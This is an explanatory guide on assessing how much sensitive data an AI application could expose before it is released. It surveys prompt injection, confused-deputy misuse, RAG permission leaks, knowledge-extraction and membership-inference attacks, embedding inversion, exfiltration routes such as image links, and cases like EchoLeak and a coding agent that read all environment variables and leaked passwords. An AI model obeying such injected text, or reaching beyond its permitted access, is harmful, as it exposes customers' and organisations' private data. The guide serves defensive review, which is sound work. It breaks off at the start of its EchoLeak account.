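# Using sensitive-data exposure to decide which AI systems go into production

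## How an AI application can give away data

An LLM application is software that combines a large language model (LLM), a program that predicts and produces text, with instructions, data sources and sometimes other software. Organisations use these applications to answer customers, summarise documents, write code and search their own files. Most are useful only if they can read things the organisation would never publish. Before an application goes into production, where it handles real requests with real data, someone has to decide whether releasing it is acceptable, given the data it can access.

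One basis for deciding whether an AI application goes into production is its exposure, meaning the sensitive data an attacker could obtain through it. Exposure depends on what the application can read, who can supply text that it processes, and how data can leave it. Data is sensitive if disclosing it would cause harm or breach a duty. This includes personal, confidential and regulated data, and credentials such as passwords and access keys.

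### The parts of an application

By itself, a language model takes in text and puts out text, so it can't look up an order or send an email. Developers add such abilities by connecting tools, which are functions the model can call, such as a database query or a web request. To call a tool, the model writes a request that names the function and its inputs. Ordinary software, not the model, then runs the function and returns the result to the model as more text.

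Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies documents in a similar way. Software searches a document store for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model with the question, so the model can answer from material that was not in its training data.

An agent is an LLM application that chooses and carries out several steps with tools. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, lists an agent's usual parts as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Agents are appealing mostly because they work without continuous human intervention.

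A hypothetical retailer wants to release a support assistant that reads incoming customer emails and searches 5,000 internal help articles for relevant passages. The assistant can read all 200,000 customer records through one service account, which is a login for a program rather than a person. It writes and sends replies without human review.

This design is ordinary. *AI agents are exposing a security gap* (RK, 2026) reports that developers often give agents service accounts with far more access than the task needs because that is the fastest way to get a demo working. Real retailers run comparable products, and *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026) covers a security company's finding that a major retailer's assistant was vulnerable.

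### One sequence of tokens

Suppose a customer emails a retailer to ask where a parcel is. Software builds the model's input from the retailer's standing instructions (be polite, discuss only the customer's own orders), the email, a few passages from the help articles and, once the model has called the database tool, the customer's record. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments.

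*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of prompt injection, splits this input into three parts: the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions; the user's message; and data segments, such as retrieved documents and tool outputs. A well-trained model should follow the first two and treat the data segments only as material, but nothing in the input sequence enforces this.

Developers use special markers to label which text in the model's input comes from the user and which comes from a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much those labels matter inside the model. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal states, using identical text under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When they ran the classifiers on injected text, it registered as the role it imitated,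 whatever its label. For example, a command on a web page registered as a user's command if it sounded like one. The degree of confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate ranged from 2% where confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

There is a theoretical version of the same point. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, asked how well anyone could tell, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from trusted instructions or from untrusted content. If the two sources are equally likely, the best possible guesser still errs at a rate of

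error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of representations differ. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical. At a TV of 0.98 the best guesser is wrong once in a hundred times, and an attacker is free to go looking for that one case.

The word "send" starts out as the same string of numbers whether it appears in the retailer's instructions or in a stranger's email, so some overlap is certain at the first layer. Deeper in the network, each representation also reflects the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume overlap there without proving it. Their impossibility result is therefore less absolute than it first looks, though the classifier experiments support it. The theorem also covers only systems in which the model's own computation decides whether a tool call goes ahead. It doesn't apply if separate software outside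 the model's control makes that decision.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), a blog post published on 12 September, introduced the name. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was asked to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the translation request and output something else, and GPT-3 did so. Goodside then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks, but GPT-3 still followed the injected instruction.

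Willison traced the problem to developers joining their own instructions and the user's text into one string when they built on GPT-3. He compared it to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database doesn't run the input as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but in an April 2023 update he wrote that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

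*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a cure. A database handles commands and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between them, even when developers try to teach it one.

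In Goodside's examples, the attacker was also the user and typed straight into the application, which is called direct prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) was the first to describe indirect prompt injection, which arrives in content the model reads on someone else's behalf. The attacker doesn't need access to the application and only has to write something it will later retrieve. The paper found that text on a web page, invisible to the person reading the page, could steer the Bing chat assistant in the browser's sidebar. It also predicted attacks on personal assistants that read emails, access personal data and send emails, a description that nearly fits the retailer's support assistant.

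An injection sent to a support mailbox is hard to assign to either form, since the customer who writes in is in some sense the user. Damianakis and Psounis count an email body as a channel for indirect injection. Whichever form it is, the retailer should worry that anyone with an email address can put text in front of the model. Every incoming message is therefore untrusted content, meaning text, images or tool output that someone the organisation does not trust could have written or altered.

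The most effective prompt injection attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). One example from 2025 was an email that read like a routine follow-up about restructuring materials. It listed action items, claimed that the reader's AI assistant had full authorisation to process employee profiles, and asked for an employee's name and address to be sent to an outside "compliance" system. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases would find little in this email. OpenAI says that spotting such a message is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

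Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement in the field that prompt injection can be contained but not, in practice, solved. OpenAI describes it as a long-term challenge, like online scams that target people. An organisation deciding whether to release an AI application should therefore assume that some injections will work, and ask what data they could expose.

### The confused deputy

An AI application can give away data when an attacker induces it to use access that the attacker lacks. Computer security has long called a program misused in this way a confused deputy.

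Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* takes its name from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Anyone who ran Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user named the billing file to receive the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

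The user had no right to touch that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to tell the system which of its two sources of authority it was using. Hardy argues that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when someone widened the compiler's permissions. The same thing can happen to a pilot project as it collects access rights.

An ordinary confused deputy can be repaired by tying each action to the authority of the person who asked for it. David C doubts that a language model can be repaired this way and calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". If it can't be, an injection could at worst do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the model's tools. In the retailer's case, that attacker would have access to 200,000 customer records and could send mail from the company's address. A given attack may fail or only partly succeed, but the maximum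 harm depends entirely on the choices the retailer made when it set up the account.

### Three ways data gets out

Deliberate attack is the most discussed route, but data also leaves without one.

The application may reveal data to a user who should not see it, even if nobody tries to trick it. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that in a RAG system a user may retrieve documents they have no right to read, even if the model itself is safe. The practitioner guide *LLM Prompt Injection* warns that one user can reach another's records if the feature doesn't check authorisation properly. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. At the retailer, a customer might ask how refunds work and get back a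 passage from an internal article on how staff spot fraudulent claims, because the search was allowed to return it.

An AI application can also leak data by mistake. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reported on a coding assistant that leaked live passwords without being attacked. It couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables on the computer instead. RK notes that a single reasoning error, given broad permissions, can send a message to the wrong recipient. The support assistant could do this whenever two customers share a name.

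The third way is extraction, in which an attacker uses the application to get data out. Someone emails the retailer what looks like a delivery complaint but includes instructions to look up other customers and put their details in the reply. The assistant reads the email, queries the database with its service account and sends the reply. This attack combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, which practitioners call the lethal trifecta. Extraction has also happened outside the laboratory. Damianakis and Psounis list a working exploit that took data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything.

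These routes need different remedies. Checking who is asking before each search would protect the fraud article, but it would not stop a mix-up between two customers who are both entitled to write in. Natanzi and Tang similarly observe that access controls on retrieval do not protect a secret that a developer has pasted into the system prompt. All three routes can expose any of the application's reachable data, meaning everything it could read with its credentials, whether or not its task needs it.

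### Normal behaviour is the wrong measure

The decision to release an application has to rest on what it could be made to reveal, and testing it on its ordinary work doesn't show that. Suppose the retailer sends its assistant hundreds of ordinary emails and every reply mentions only the right customer. That is good evidence about mistakes and some evidence about answers to the wrong people, but almost none about extraction, because an attacker will write emails that the testers didn't think of.

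The decision should take into account how likely an attack is to succeed, but a model's tendency to refuse doesn't limit what happens when it complies. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. Human support staff also fall for false stories, and companies still employ them. OpenAI makes the same comparison and notes that the employer expects a support worker to be misled now and then, so a separate system caps the refunds the worker can give.

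The retailer's assistant has no such cap. A typical reply needs one customer's record, while the service account can access 200,000. A single reply might not hold them all, but the attacker can email again, and because no one reviews the replies, the leak could go unnoticed for a while. David C warns that a system may not be a good use for a language model if its security can't tolerate the risk that remains after careful design.

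## Listing the data the system can reach

The release decision starts with an inventory of the data the application can reach, which records how sensitive each source is and how much of it the task needs. A product description can't replace this inventory, because it would explain what the retailer's assistant is for but omit the 200,000 customer records its login can reach.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends keeping an inventory of pilots as well as production systems. For each agent, the inventory should name an accountable owner, state the business purpose, and list the systems and data the agent can reach and the actions it can take.

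### Where to look

The list starts with the connectors, which link the application to other systems, and the credentials they use. For each credential, the reviewer asks the administrator of the other system what data it gives access to, then counts the records. A tool's name is a poor guide to its access, since a tool called "look up order" may run on an account that can read every table in the database. Each entry needs a date because connectors change. OpenAI warns that an update can give a read-only connector a new write action or a new destination.

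Some applications don't need a live connector. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical-support assistant at a government agency that answers from past tickets and has no access to the live database. A fixed rule outside the model notifies users of this limit and offers them a read-only query instead.

The list should also include the document stores that the application searches, based on what is actually in the index rather than what someone meant to put there. Old support tickets need a careful look because customers sometimes paste in keys and logs that nobody asked for. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, explained in September 2025 that attackers had broken into the software firm Salesloft and obtained the credentials that connected its Drift chat agent to customers' Salesforce databases. Those credentials were enough to get the data without prompt injection. Cloudflare used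 Drift on its website, and the attackers took the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, according to Salesforce Ben, a trade site. Security Boulevard's *Salesloft Drift Breach Rolls Up Cloudflare, Palo Alto, Zscaler and Others* (2025) reports that Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens, which are access keys for software, in the compromised data.

The system may also reach conversation memory, since many applications store earlier exchanges and give them back to the model later. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) points out that material can stay in a conversation without a check at each turn that the user is still allowed to see it. If the application searches its memory the same way it searches a document store, an attacker can use the same extraction methods on both, as *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes.

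The system prompt belongs on the list because attackers can often get a model to repeat it. Logs belong there too, because a log of full inputs holds a copy of every customer record the model has read, often in a place with looser access rules than the database. The list should also include whether the application can read its own logs, and who else can.

The list should also include data on the machine the application runs on. Passwords and keys are often stored in configuration files or environment variables, which is where the coding assistant in the previous section found the passwords it leaked. Any tool that can read files or run commands can reach them.

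The last step is to follow the links to other agents and tools. If the retailer's assistant could pass refund questions to a finance agent that reads bank details, those details would belong in the assistant's inventory. The search continues through each agent the assistant can call until nothing new turns up.

### Whose access the application uses

The retailer's assistant uses a shared service account, so every request can reach the same data, whoever sent it. With delegated access, the application instead acts with the permissions of the person asking, usually by passing along a token from that person's login. Arceo and Narsing observe that agents tend to call tools with their own credentials rather than the user's, which can expose data the user has no right to see.

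Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service for AI applications, can check both the application's access and the user's. According to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)*, a protected document appears in the results only if the application has a role that lets it search and the user's token matches the document's permissions. A query without a user token returns only public documents. Two preview versions from 2025 returned every document to an application with a service key, even if it sent no user token. Microsoft changed this in November 2025, but it is still a good reason to test permission checks with a query that has no user token.

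With delegated access, where an assistant has the same permissions as the person using it, the inventory needs one count of the data an ordinary user can reach and another for the user with the widest permissions. An attacker who plants an instruction in a document gets the access of the user whose assistant reads it, who could be a trainee or the finance director.

Delegation is harder for the retailer because its customers have no database accounts and anyone can forge the sender's address on an email. Until the retailer can reliably tell who is writing, it has no user's permissions to pass along.

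### Reach before and after controls

OpenAI's guide separates three concepts that people often confuse when discussing an agent's access. The *reachable surface* is everything open to the agent, including data, other systems, actions and places it can send information. The *effective blast radius* is the harm still possible once security controls are enforced. The *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

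OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. It may read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders, so it has broad reach. If a person must approve each message, the agent can't send one on its own. But it has still read the records, and it could send them out by another permitted route, such as a web request. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both what the agent reads and what it can send.

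The retailer's assistant sends its own replies, so the worst it can do by itself is send an email containing other customers' details. If staff approved every reply and data could leave only by email, the worst it could do by itself would be to put those details in a draft on a screen. It could still reach 200,000 records. How many of them were actually exposed would depend on how carefully staff read the drafts, which is difficult to know before release. The inventory should therefore list the data the system can reach before any controls are applied, so that a change to the approval step doesn't make the whole list wrong.

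### Rating what turns up

Many organisations sort data into four levels. Public data, such as the retailer's returns policy, is published or could be. Internal data, which includes most of the help articles, is for staff but would do little harm if it leaked. Confidential data, such as the article on how staff spot fraudulent claims, would do real damage if it leaked. Regulated data comes with legal duties, and includes the customer records because they are personal data. These labels help in deciding who may handle a document, but they don't measure how bad a leak would be, since a delivery address and a psychiatric history are both regulated.

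NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199, rates the harm directly. It is the US government's standard for its own unclassified systems outside national security, and private companies can use it too. It asks how much damage would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and rates each separately:

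| Impact | Expected effect on the organisation or on individuals | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Minor |
| Moderate | Serious | Significant |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | Major |

The confidentiality rating is the relevant one for data exposure. High impact on individuals means loss of life or life-threatening injury, so a leak of shopping records would rarely be rated high on that ground, though the cost to the company could still be high.

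A system takes the highest rating of any type of information in it, which FIPS 199 calls the high water mark. In one of its examples, a purchasing system holds sensitive contract information rated moderate for confidentiality and routine administrative information rated low, so the system is also rated moderate. Similarly, a forgotten salary spreadsheet among the retailer's help articles could raise the rating of the whole assistant. Password files and encryption keys need the same level of protection as the most sensitive user data on the system.

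Because the high water mark is a maximum, it doesn't rise when many low-rated items add up to a larger risk. Leaking one customer's address and last order does little harm, but with 200,000 of these records a criminal could pick out everyone who bought an expensive laptop last week and send each one a convincing fake delivery notice. Different kinds of information that are harmless alone can also be harmful together. If one help article gives the refund value below which staff skip checks and another explains how the retailer recognises repeat claimants, together they show how to commit refund fraud. A language model makes such information easier to combine, since people use it to collect and summarise scattered facts.

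How a data store is organised can also concentrate sensitive facts. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared stores that held whole documents, fixed-length passages, or short statements linking two things, such as a patient and an illness. Attackers got the most sensitive information per word from the short statements. An inventory should therefore rate the sensitivity of each collection as a whole, as well as that of a single record.

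### How document search loses permissions

In the previous section, a customer asking about refunds received a passage from the fraud article. This can happen even if the article has correct permissions in its original folder, because of how RAG systems build their indexes.

To build an index, a program first reads the documents, usually through a privileged account that can open all of them. It cuts them into passages, or chunks, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector *q*, and the system compares it with each passage vector *d*, commonly by cosine similarity:

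similarity(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The system gives the model the *k* passages that score highest, and the score doesn't depend on who is asking. The original folder had a list of people allowed to open each file, but the index holds only a copy of the text unless someone copies the permissions too.

Arceo and Narsing, who work at Red Hat, write the missing condition like this. For a user *u* and a relevance threshold θ, the system should return a passage only if

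relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit

where *P* is the access policy. They tested it on 300 synthetic documents divided equally between three departments: finance, engineering and legal. Users from one department asked 300 questions aimed at another's documents. Without the permission check, 98–100% of these questions returned at least one passage the user had no right to see. With it, none did. They also sent 90 prompt injections, of which 62–80% retrieved another department's data without the check and none with it. The zeros follow from the design, since a forbidden passage never reaches the model, and they depend on every document having the right owner on record. The more informative result is the 98%, because the questions needed no trick to cross from one department to another.

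### Filtering before or after the search

A system can check permissions during the similarity search, so that it considers only permitted passages, or it can search everything and then remove what the user may not see. Filtering afterwards is easier to add to an existing product, but it has two problems.

One problem with removing forbidden passages after the search is that too few permitted ones may remain. Suppose the system wants five passages, so it fetches the 25 nearest and then removes the forbidden ones. If a user may see 1% of the store and permission is unrelated to rank, the 25 will contain an average of 0.25 permitted passages. Arceo and Narsing measured the effect on a database that could only filter afterwards, fetching five times as many passages as it needed. The search found all the relevant permitted passages when the store held 100 passages, but only 0.2% of them when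 it held 50,000. Nothing leaked, but the search was useless in the larger store, and a team in that position will be tempted to loosen the filter.

The other problem with filtering afterwards is that a single bug can expose everything the filter was meant to hide. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an insurance officer who is allowed to see claim 4471 but not claim 4472. The store has already returned claim 4472, and only one piece of code keeps it from the model. The book calls this pattern the weakest of those it compares and insufficient alone. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated the kind of bugs that occur in application-level filters and found that 2 of 1,000 queries leaked another customer's data. None did when the database itself enforced the rule on each row. At the simulated leak rate, an assistant that answers 1,000 emails a day would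 leak data about 700 times a year.

Using a language model to decide who may see which data is even less reliable. *ARBITER* (2025) reports 85% accuracy for such a filter. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that fixed permission checks on clean data stop leaks, but leaks return when a system has to infer permissions from language or when the labels are wrong. One confidentiality filter caught only 74% of what it should have when users left project names out of their questions.

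### Permissions on every passage

Filtering during the search requires each passage to be stored with its own permissions. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes how its engineers did this for a customer with highly sensitive files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. Their program read each file's permissions, including those inherited from its folder, and stored the permitted users and groups beside the text in the index. Each search then filtered on the identity of the person asking. The engineers used permanent ID numbers rather than email addresses, because addresses change. They also did not give the indexing program permission to read every site in the organisation, which is a common shortcut.

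The program can easily lose the permissions when it cuts documents into passages. Microsoft warns that sensitivity labels must also be copied onto each passage, or the search won't filter individual passages. Azure AI Search supports up to 32 permission entries per file for one kind of storage and 1,000 for SharePoint, and it may not enforce entries beyond the limit.

Even a correct copy of the permissions goes out of date. If a manager removes someone's access to a file, that person can still get the contents through the assistant until the index next synchronises. Amazon's service also relies on a copy. According to AWS's *Document-level access controls*, it collects permissions and group memberships in advance and applies them when a query arrives. Microsoft's customer accepted a limited delay. The inventory should record the longest possible delay for each index, since a day may be fine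 for help articles but far too long for the files of someone who has just been dismissed.

A perfect filter also reproduces any mistakes in the original permissions. Microsoft lists oversharing among the most common risks of deploying its Copilot assistant, which shows people anything they already have permission to open. A salary file shared with the whole company might have gone unnoticed for years because nobody knew where to look, but with Copilot someone only has to ask about salaries. Microsoft says typical causes include sites open to everyone in the organisation and folders whose permissions don't match those of the site above them. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* cites an estimate by the security vendor Concentric AI that 16% of business-critical data in the average Microsoft 365 organisation is overshared. Concentric AI sells products in this area,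 so the figure is best treated as a rough guide. An organisation can count its own cases, and Microsoft scheduled a report for August 2026 that lists every item shared with everyone.

A mixed index is riskiest for companies that serve several customers, or tenants, from one system. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) notes that one tenant could write a query to land close to another tenant's data, and that shared caches can also leak. Separate indexes keep each search within one tenant's data but require duplication. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) also describes newer schemes that transform the vectors differently for each access policy, so that a query only matches passages under the same policy. Separate databases still need separate, well-protected passwords. In a small test in *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026),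 attackers compromised the credentials of 2 of 35 tenant databases.

### Copying a document store through its answers

Someone without direct access to an index can still copy much of it by asking the system questions. Most of these attacks combine text that steers the search towards part of the index with text that tells the model to repeat what the search returned.

*SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) automates the process without using a language model to write the queries. The program sends an opening query with a command to copy out every retrieved passage, and saves what comes back. It then replaces words in a stolen passage until the passage's vector, computed with the attacker's own embedding model, is far from everything already tried. The altered text becomes the next query, which tends to retrieve passages the attacker hasn't seen. The attacker doesn't need to know the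 size or subject of the store, or which models the target uses.

Researchers tested the attack on five systems, each holding 1,000 documents. Limited to 1,000 or 2,000 queries, the attack recovered between 68.5% and 96.9% of the documents, and it needed between 208 and 997 queries to recover half. A document counted as recovered if the stolen text overlapped substantially with the original, so not every copy was perfect. When the researchers added a moderation model that checked both queries and answers, the attack still recovered between 50.7% and 96.3% of the documents.

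The systems under attack used small open models. In a comparison of six attacks and four defences, Qi and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reproduced more of the retrieved text than the open models did when told to copy it, apparently because they follow instructions better. Both GPT models date from 2024, and newer models may refuse such commands more often. But one of the six attacks, IKEA, asks ordinary-looking questions instead of giving commands, and collects the answers. A filter that blocked most of the other attacks' queries did not stop it. IKEA gets paraphrases rather than exact copies, but those may be enough for a competitor.

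The strongest defence that Qi and colleagues tested was a minimum similarity score, below which the system returns nothing. A threshold of 0.5 or more cut extraction to almost zero for nearly every attack. It also removed many passages that honest users needed, so a support assistant with this setting might fail to find the returns policy when a customer asks about it.

The retailer's 5,000 help articles therefore count as reachable in bulk, even though a reply quotes only a few passages. The store is five times the size of those in the SNAPRAG tests, and thousands of strange emails might attract attention. An attacker wouldn't need any of these techniques to reach the customer database, since the assistant can look up a customer directly.

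### Finding out whether a document is there

The existence of a document can itself be sensitive. If a clinic's assistant draws on patient letters, anyone who confirms that it holds a letter about a particular person learns that the person is a patient. Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a document is in the system's store. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a system tends to answer more accurately and consistently when the relevant document is there, and an attacker can measure the difference.

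*Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that tests whether a document is in the system's store with only five questions. The attacker already has a copy of the document and writes broad questions that it would answer. A separate model then splits the system's replies into claims and checks whether each follows from the document. If many do, the document is probably in the store. The attack reached an AUC of up to 0.991 on three public collections. AUC is the chance that the attack scores a document in the store higher than one outside it, so 0.5 would be guesswork. The questions looked so ordinary that GPT-4, used as a detector, caught only about 6% of them. A more sensitive detector caught more, but in the worst case it also flagged 88% of innocent queries.

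*Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and Suri, 2025) describes an earlier version of the idea, which used 30 questions per document at a cost of under two cents. Limiting what each account can learn helps less than it seems to, because an attacker can open several accounts. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) reports one test in which the AUC rose from 0.598 with one account to 0.814 with twenty.

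This threat is narrow because the attacker must already have the document. It hardly matters for the retailer's help articles, but it would matter a great deal if the retailer added complaint letters or legal settlements to the index. The inventory should therefore mark any source where confirming that a document is present would reveal something sensitive.

### Recovering text from vectors

A vector database belongs on the list because its vectors can be turned back into text, though teams sometimes leave it off because it seems to hold only numbers. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained one model to guess the text behind a vector and another to correct the guess. Their program compares the vector of each guess with the target vector and tries again, up to five times. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47.4% of short health-related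 prompts exactly, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces, and 24.5% of general ones. With a Mistral embedding model, it recovered 31.6% and 18.5%, respectively.

These texts were only 60–80 characters long, and the health prompts were questions on health topics, often with stock phrasing, not medical records. Passages in a real index are usually hundreds of words long, so exact recovery is likely to be rarer there, but an attacker seldom needs every word. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) introduced a method that doesn't need a new model for each embedding system. On emails from the energy company Enron, it exposed sensitive information at a rate above 80% for every system tested. An attacker has to get the vectors first, for example by stealing a database password. It is safest to give the vector database the same sensitivity rating as the documents behind it.

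### The retailer's inventory

Suppose the retailer works through these steps and finds that 600 of its 5,000 help articles are for staff only. It also finds that the login the assistant uses to collect new email gives access to the whole support mailbox, which holds 60,000 past conversations. The ratings use the FIPS 199 scale for confidentiality.

| Source | Sensitivity | Number reachable | Number one reply needs |
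|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Regulated; low for one, moderate for all | 200,000 | 1 |
| Past email conversations | Regulated; moderate | 60,000 | 1 |
| Help articles suitable for customers, and their vectors | Internal; low | 4,400 | Up to 5 |
| Help articles for staff only, and their vectors | Confidential; moderate | 600 | 0 |
| System prompt | Internal; low | 1 | 1 |
| Passwords and keys on the server | Confidential; moderate | 3 | 0 in the model's input |
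| Logs of inputs and replies | Regulated; moderate | 0, as the account can only write to them | 0 |

The design document did not mention the mailbox. The assistant's software passes the model only the newest email, and no tool searches the older ones, so an injected instruction couldn't retrieve them today. The table includes the older emails because the assistant's login already has access to them, and a developer who wanted the assistant to remember earlier complaints could add a search tool in an afternoon without requesting new access.

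The gap between what the assistant can reach and what it needs is widest for customer records, and closing it means redesigning how the assistant looks people up. The 600 staff articles are easier to deal with, because the assistant doesn't need them to answer customers and the retailer can remove them from the index before release.

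## Tracing how an attacker could get data out

The inventory lists the data an application can read. To find out how much of that data an attacker could obtain, a reviewer traces the routes from untrusted content, through the data, to an exit path, which is any way to send data somewhere the attacker can see it. A complete route has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns that attackers can easily exploit this combination.

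### Drawing the path

Most paths have the same outline:

untrusted content → model → reachable data → model → exit path

The model appears twice because it first reads the planted instruction and fetches the data, then receives the data and passes it on.

A reviewer can draw the paths on one sheet of paper with three columns. The left column lists every place the application takes text from, and who can write there. The middle column lists the sources in the inventory that the model can read. The right column lists every place the application's output can go, and who can see it. A path is any unbroken line across the columns that starts at a place where an outsider can write and ends at a place where an outsider can see the output.

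With *w* ways in, *s* sensitive sources and *e* exits, there are at most *w* × *s* × *e* paths. An application with four ways in, five sources and three exits could have 60 paths, too many to study one by one. But closing one exit would remove 20 of them, and closing all three would remove every path. Removing all the ways in or all the sensitive sources would do the same, so it makes sense to look for whichever of the three is easiest to eliminate. It is rarely the ways in, since many applications exist to read what outsiders write.

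The steps can happen at different times. A planted email can sit in a mailbox for weeks until someone asks the assistant a question that makes it retrieve the email. Text can also pass through several agents. RK describes a model that summarises an untrusted document and hands the summary to a second agent with write access to a production system. The document's author can now influence that system, though nobody decided to allow it. The reviewer should therefore treat the output of any model that has read untrusted content as untrusted, and keep tracing where that output goes.

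### Ways in

For each source of text, the reviewer should identify everyone who could write to it, which may include more people than usually do. RK lists customer records, support tickets, PDFs, email signatures and product reviews as places where an attacker could leave instructions. For example, a customer record belongs to the company, but the customer may have typed the delivery note in it.

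Looking at a web page is a poor way to check it for injected instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports that about 70% of the injections collected were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the code. Anyone who can edit a shared document can also add text that other readers won't notice.

Code repositories routinely take in text from strangers, including bug reports, comments and whole files. *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (The Hacker News, August 2026) reported a flaw in Amazon's coding tool Kiro. Crafted content in a project folder could make the agent send out sensitive data once the user opened the folder and messaged the agent.

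A model reads each tool's description to decide when to use it, and later reads what the tool returns. If another company supplies the tool, that company can change both the description and the output. Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an attacker can plant instructions in the data or tools a model uses, possibly without any input from the user.

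An injection stored in memory can keep working after someone deletes the message that carried it. Researchers at the security company Varonis used malicious links and poisoned memory to make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, and Microsoft patched the flaw. Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL showed that instructions can also spread between agents through files that agents keep and reread, according to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026). In that study, a one-paragraph warning nearly stopped the spread. Memory belongs in both the left and right columns of the drawing because an application writes to it and reads from it.

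### Exits, and why reviewers miss them

Messages are the most obvious way for an attacker to get data out, and the main thing to check is whether the model can set the recipient. Other routes are harder to notice because nobody built them to send data.

A web request is one way an attacker could get data out. To fetch a page, an application sends the page's address to the site that hosts it, and the address can contain other text. A tool that only reads web pages can therefore also send data to whoever owns the site. An address holds much less text than an email, but a password or a customer's phone number fits easily.

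Images and link previews work the same way, except that the program displaying the model's answer makes the request. If the answer includes an image's address, the chat window or email program loads the image automatically. A list of the model's tools would omit this route because the chat window isn't one of them.

An application can also write data to a place that outsiders read, such as a support ticket, a shared folder or a public code repository. If the application has many users, it can also leak data in its answers. For example, an instruction planted by one user might make the application store another user's data and reveal it later.

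A company that monitors only its own network may not catch any of this. In *ShadowLeak*, a demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, hidden instructions in an email made the agent find sensitive data in the user's Gmail inbox and send it to an attacker's web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the request carrying the data came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's own monitoring might have no record of it.

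### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, the best-documented case, was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which many companies had already bought. Researchers at Aim Security built a working version in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Copilot could read the victim's emails and any files the victim could open. The attacker couldn't use Copilot but could send the victim an email.

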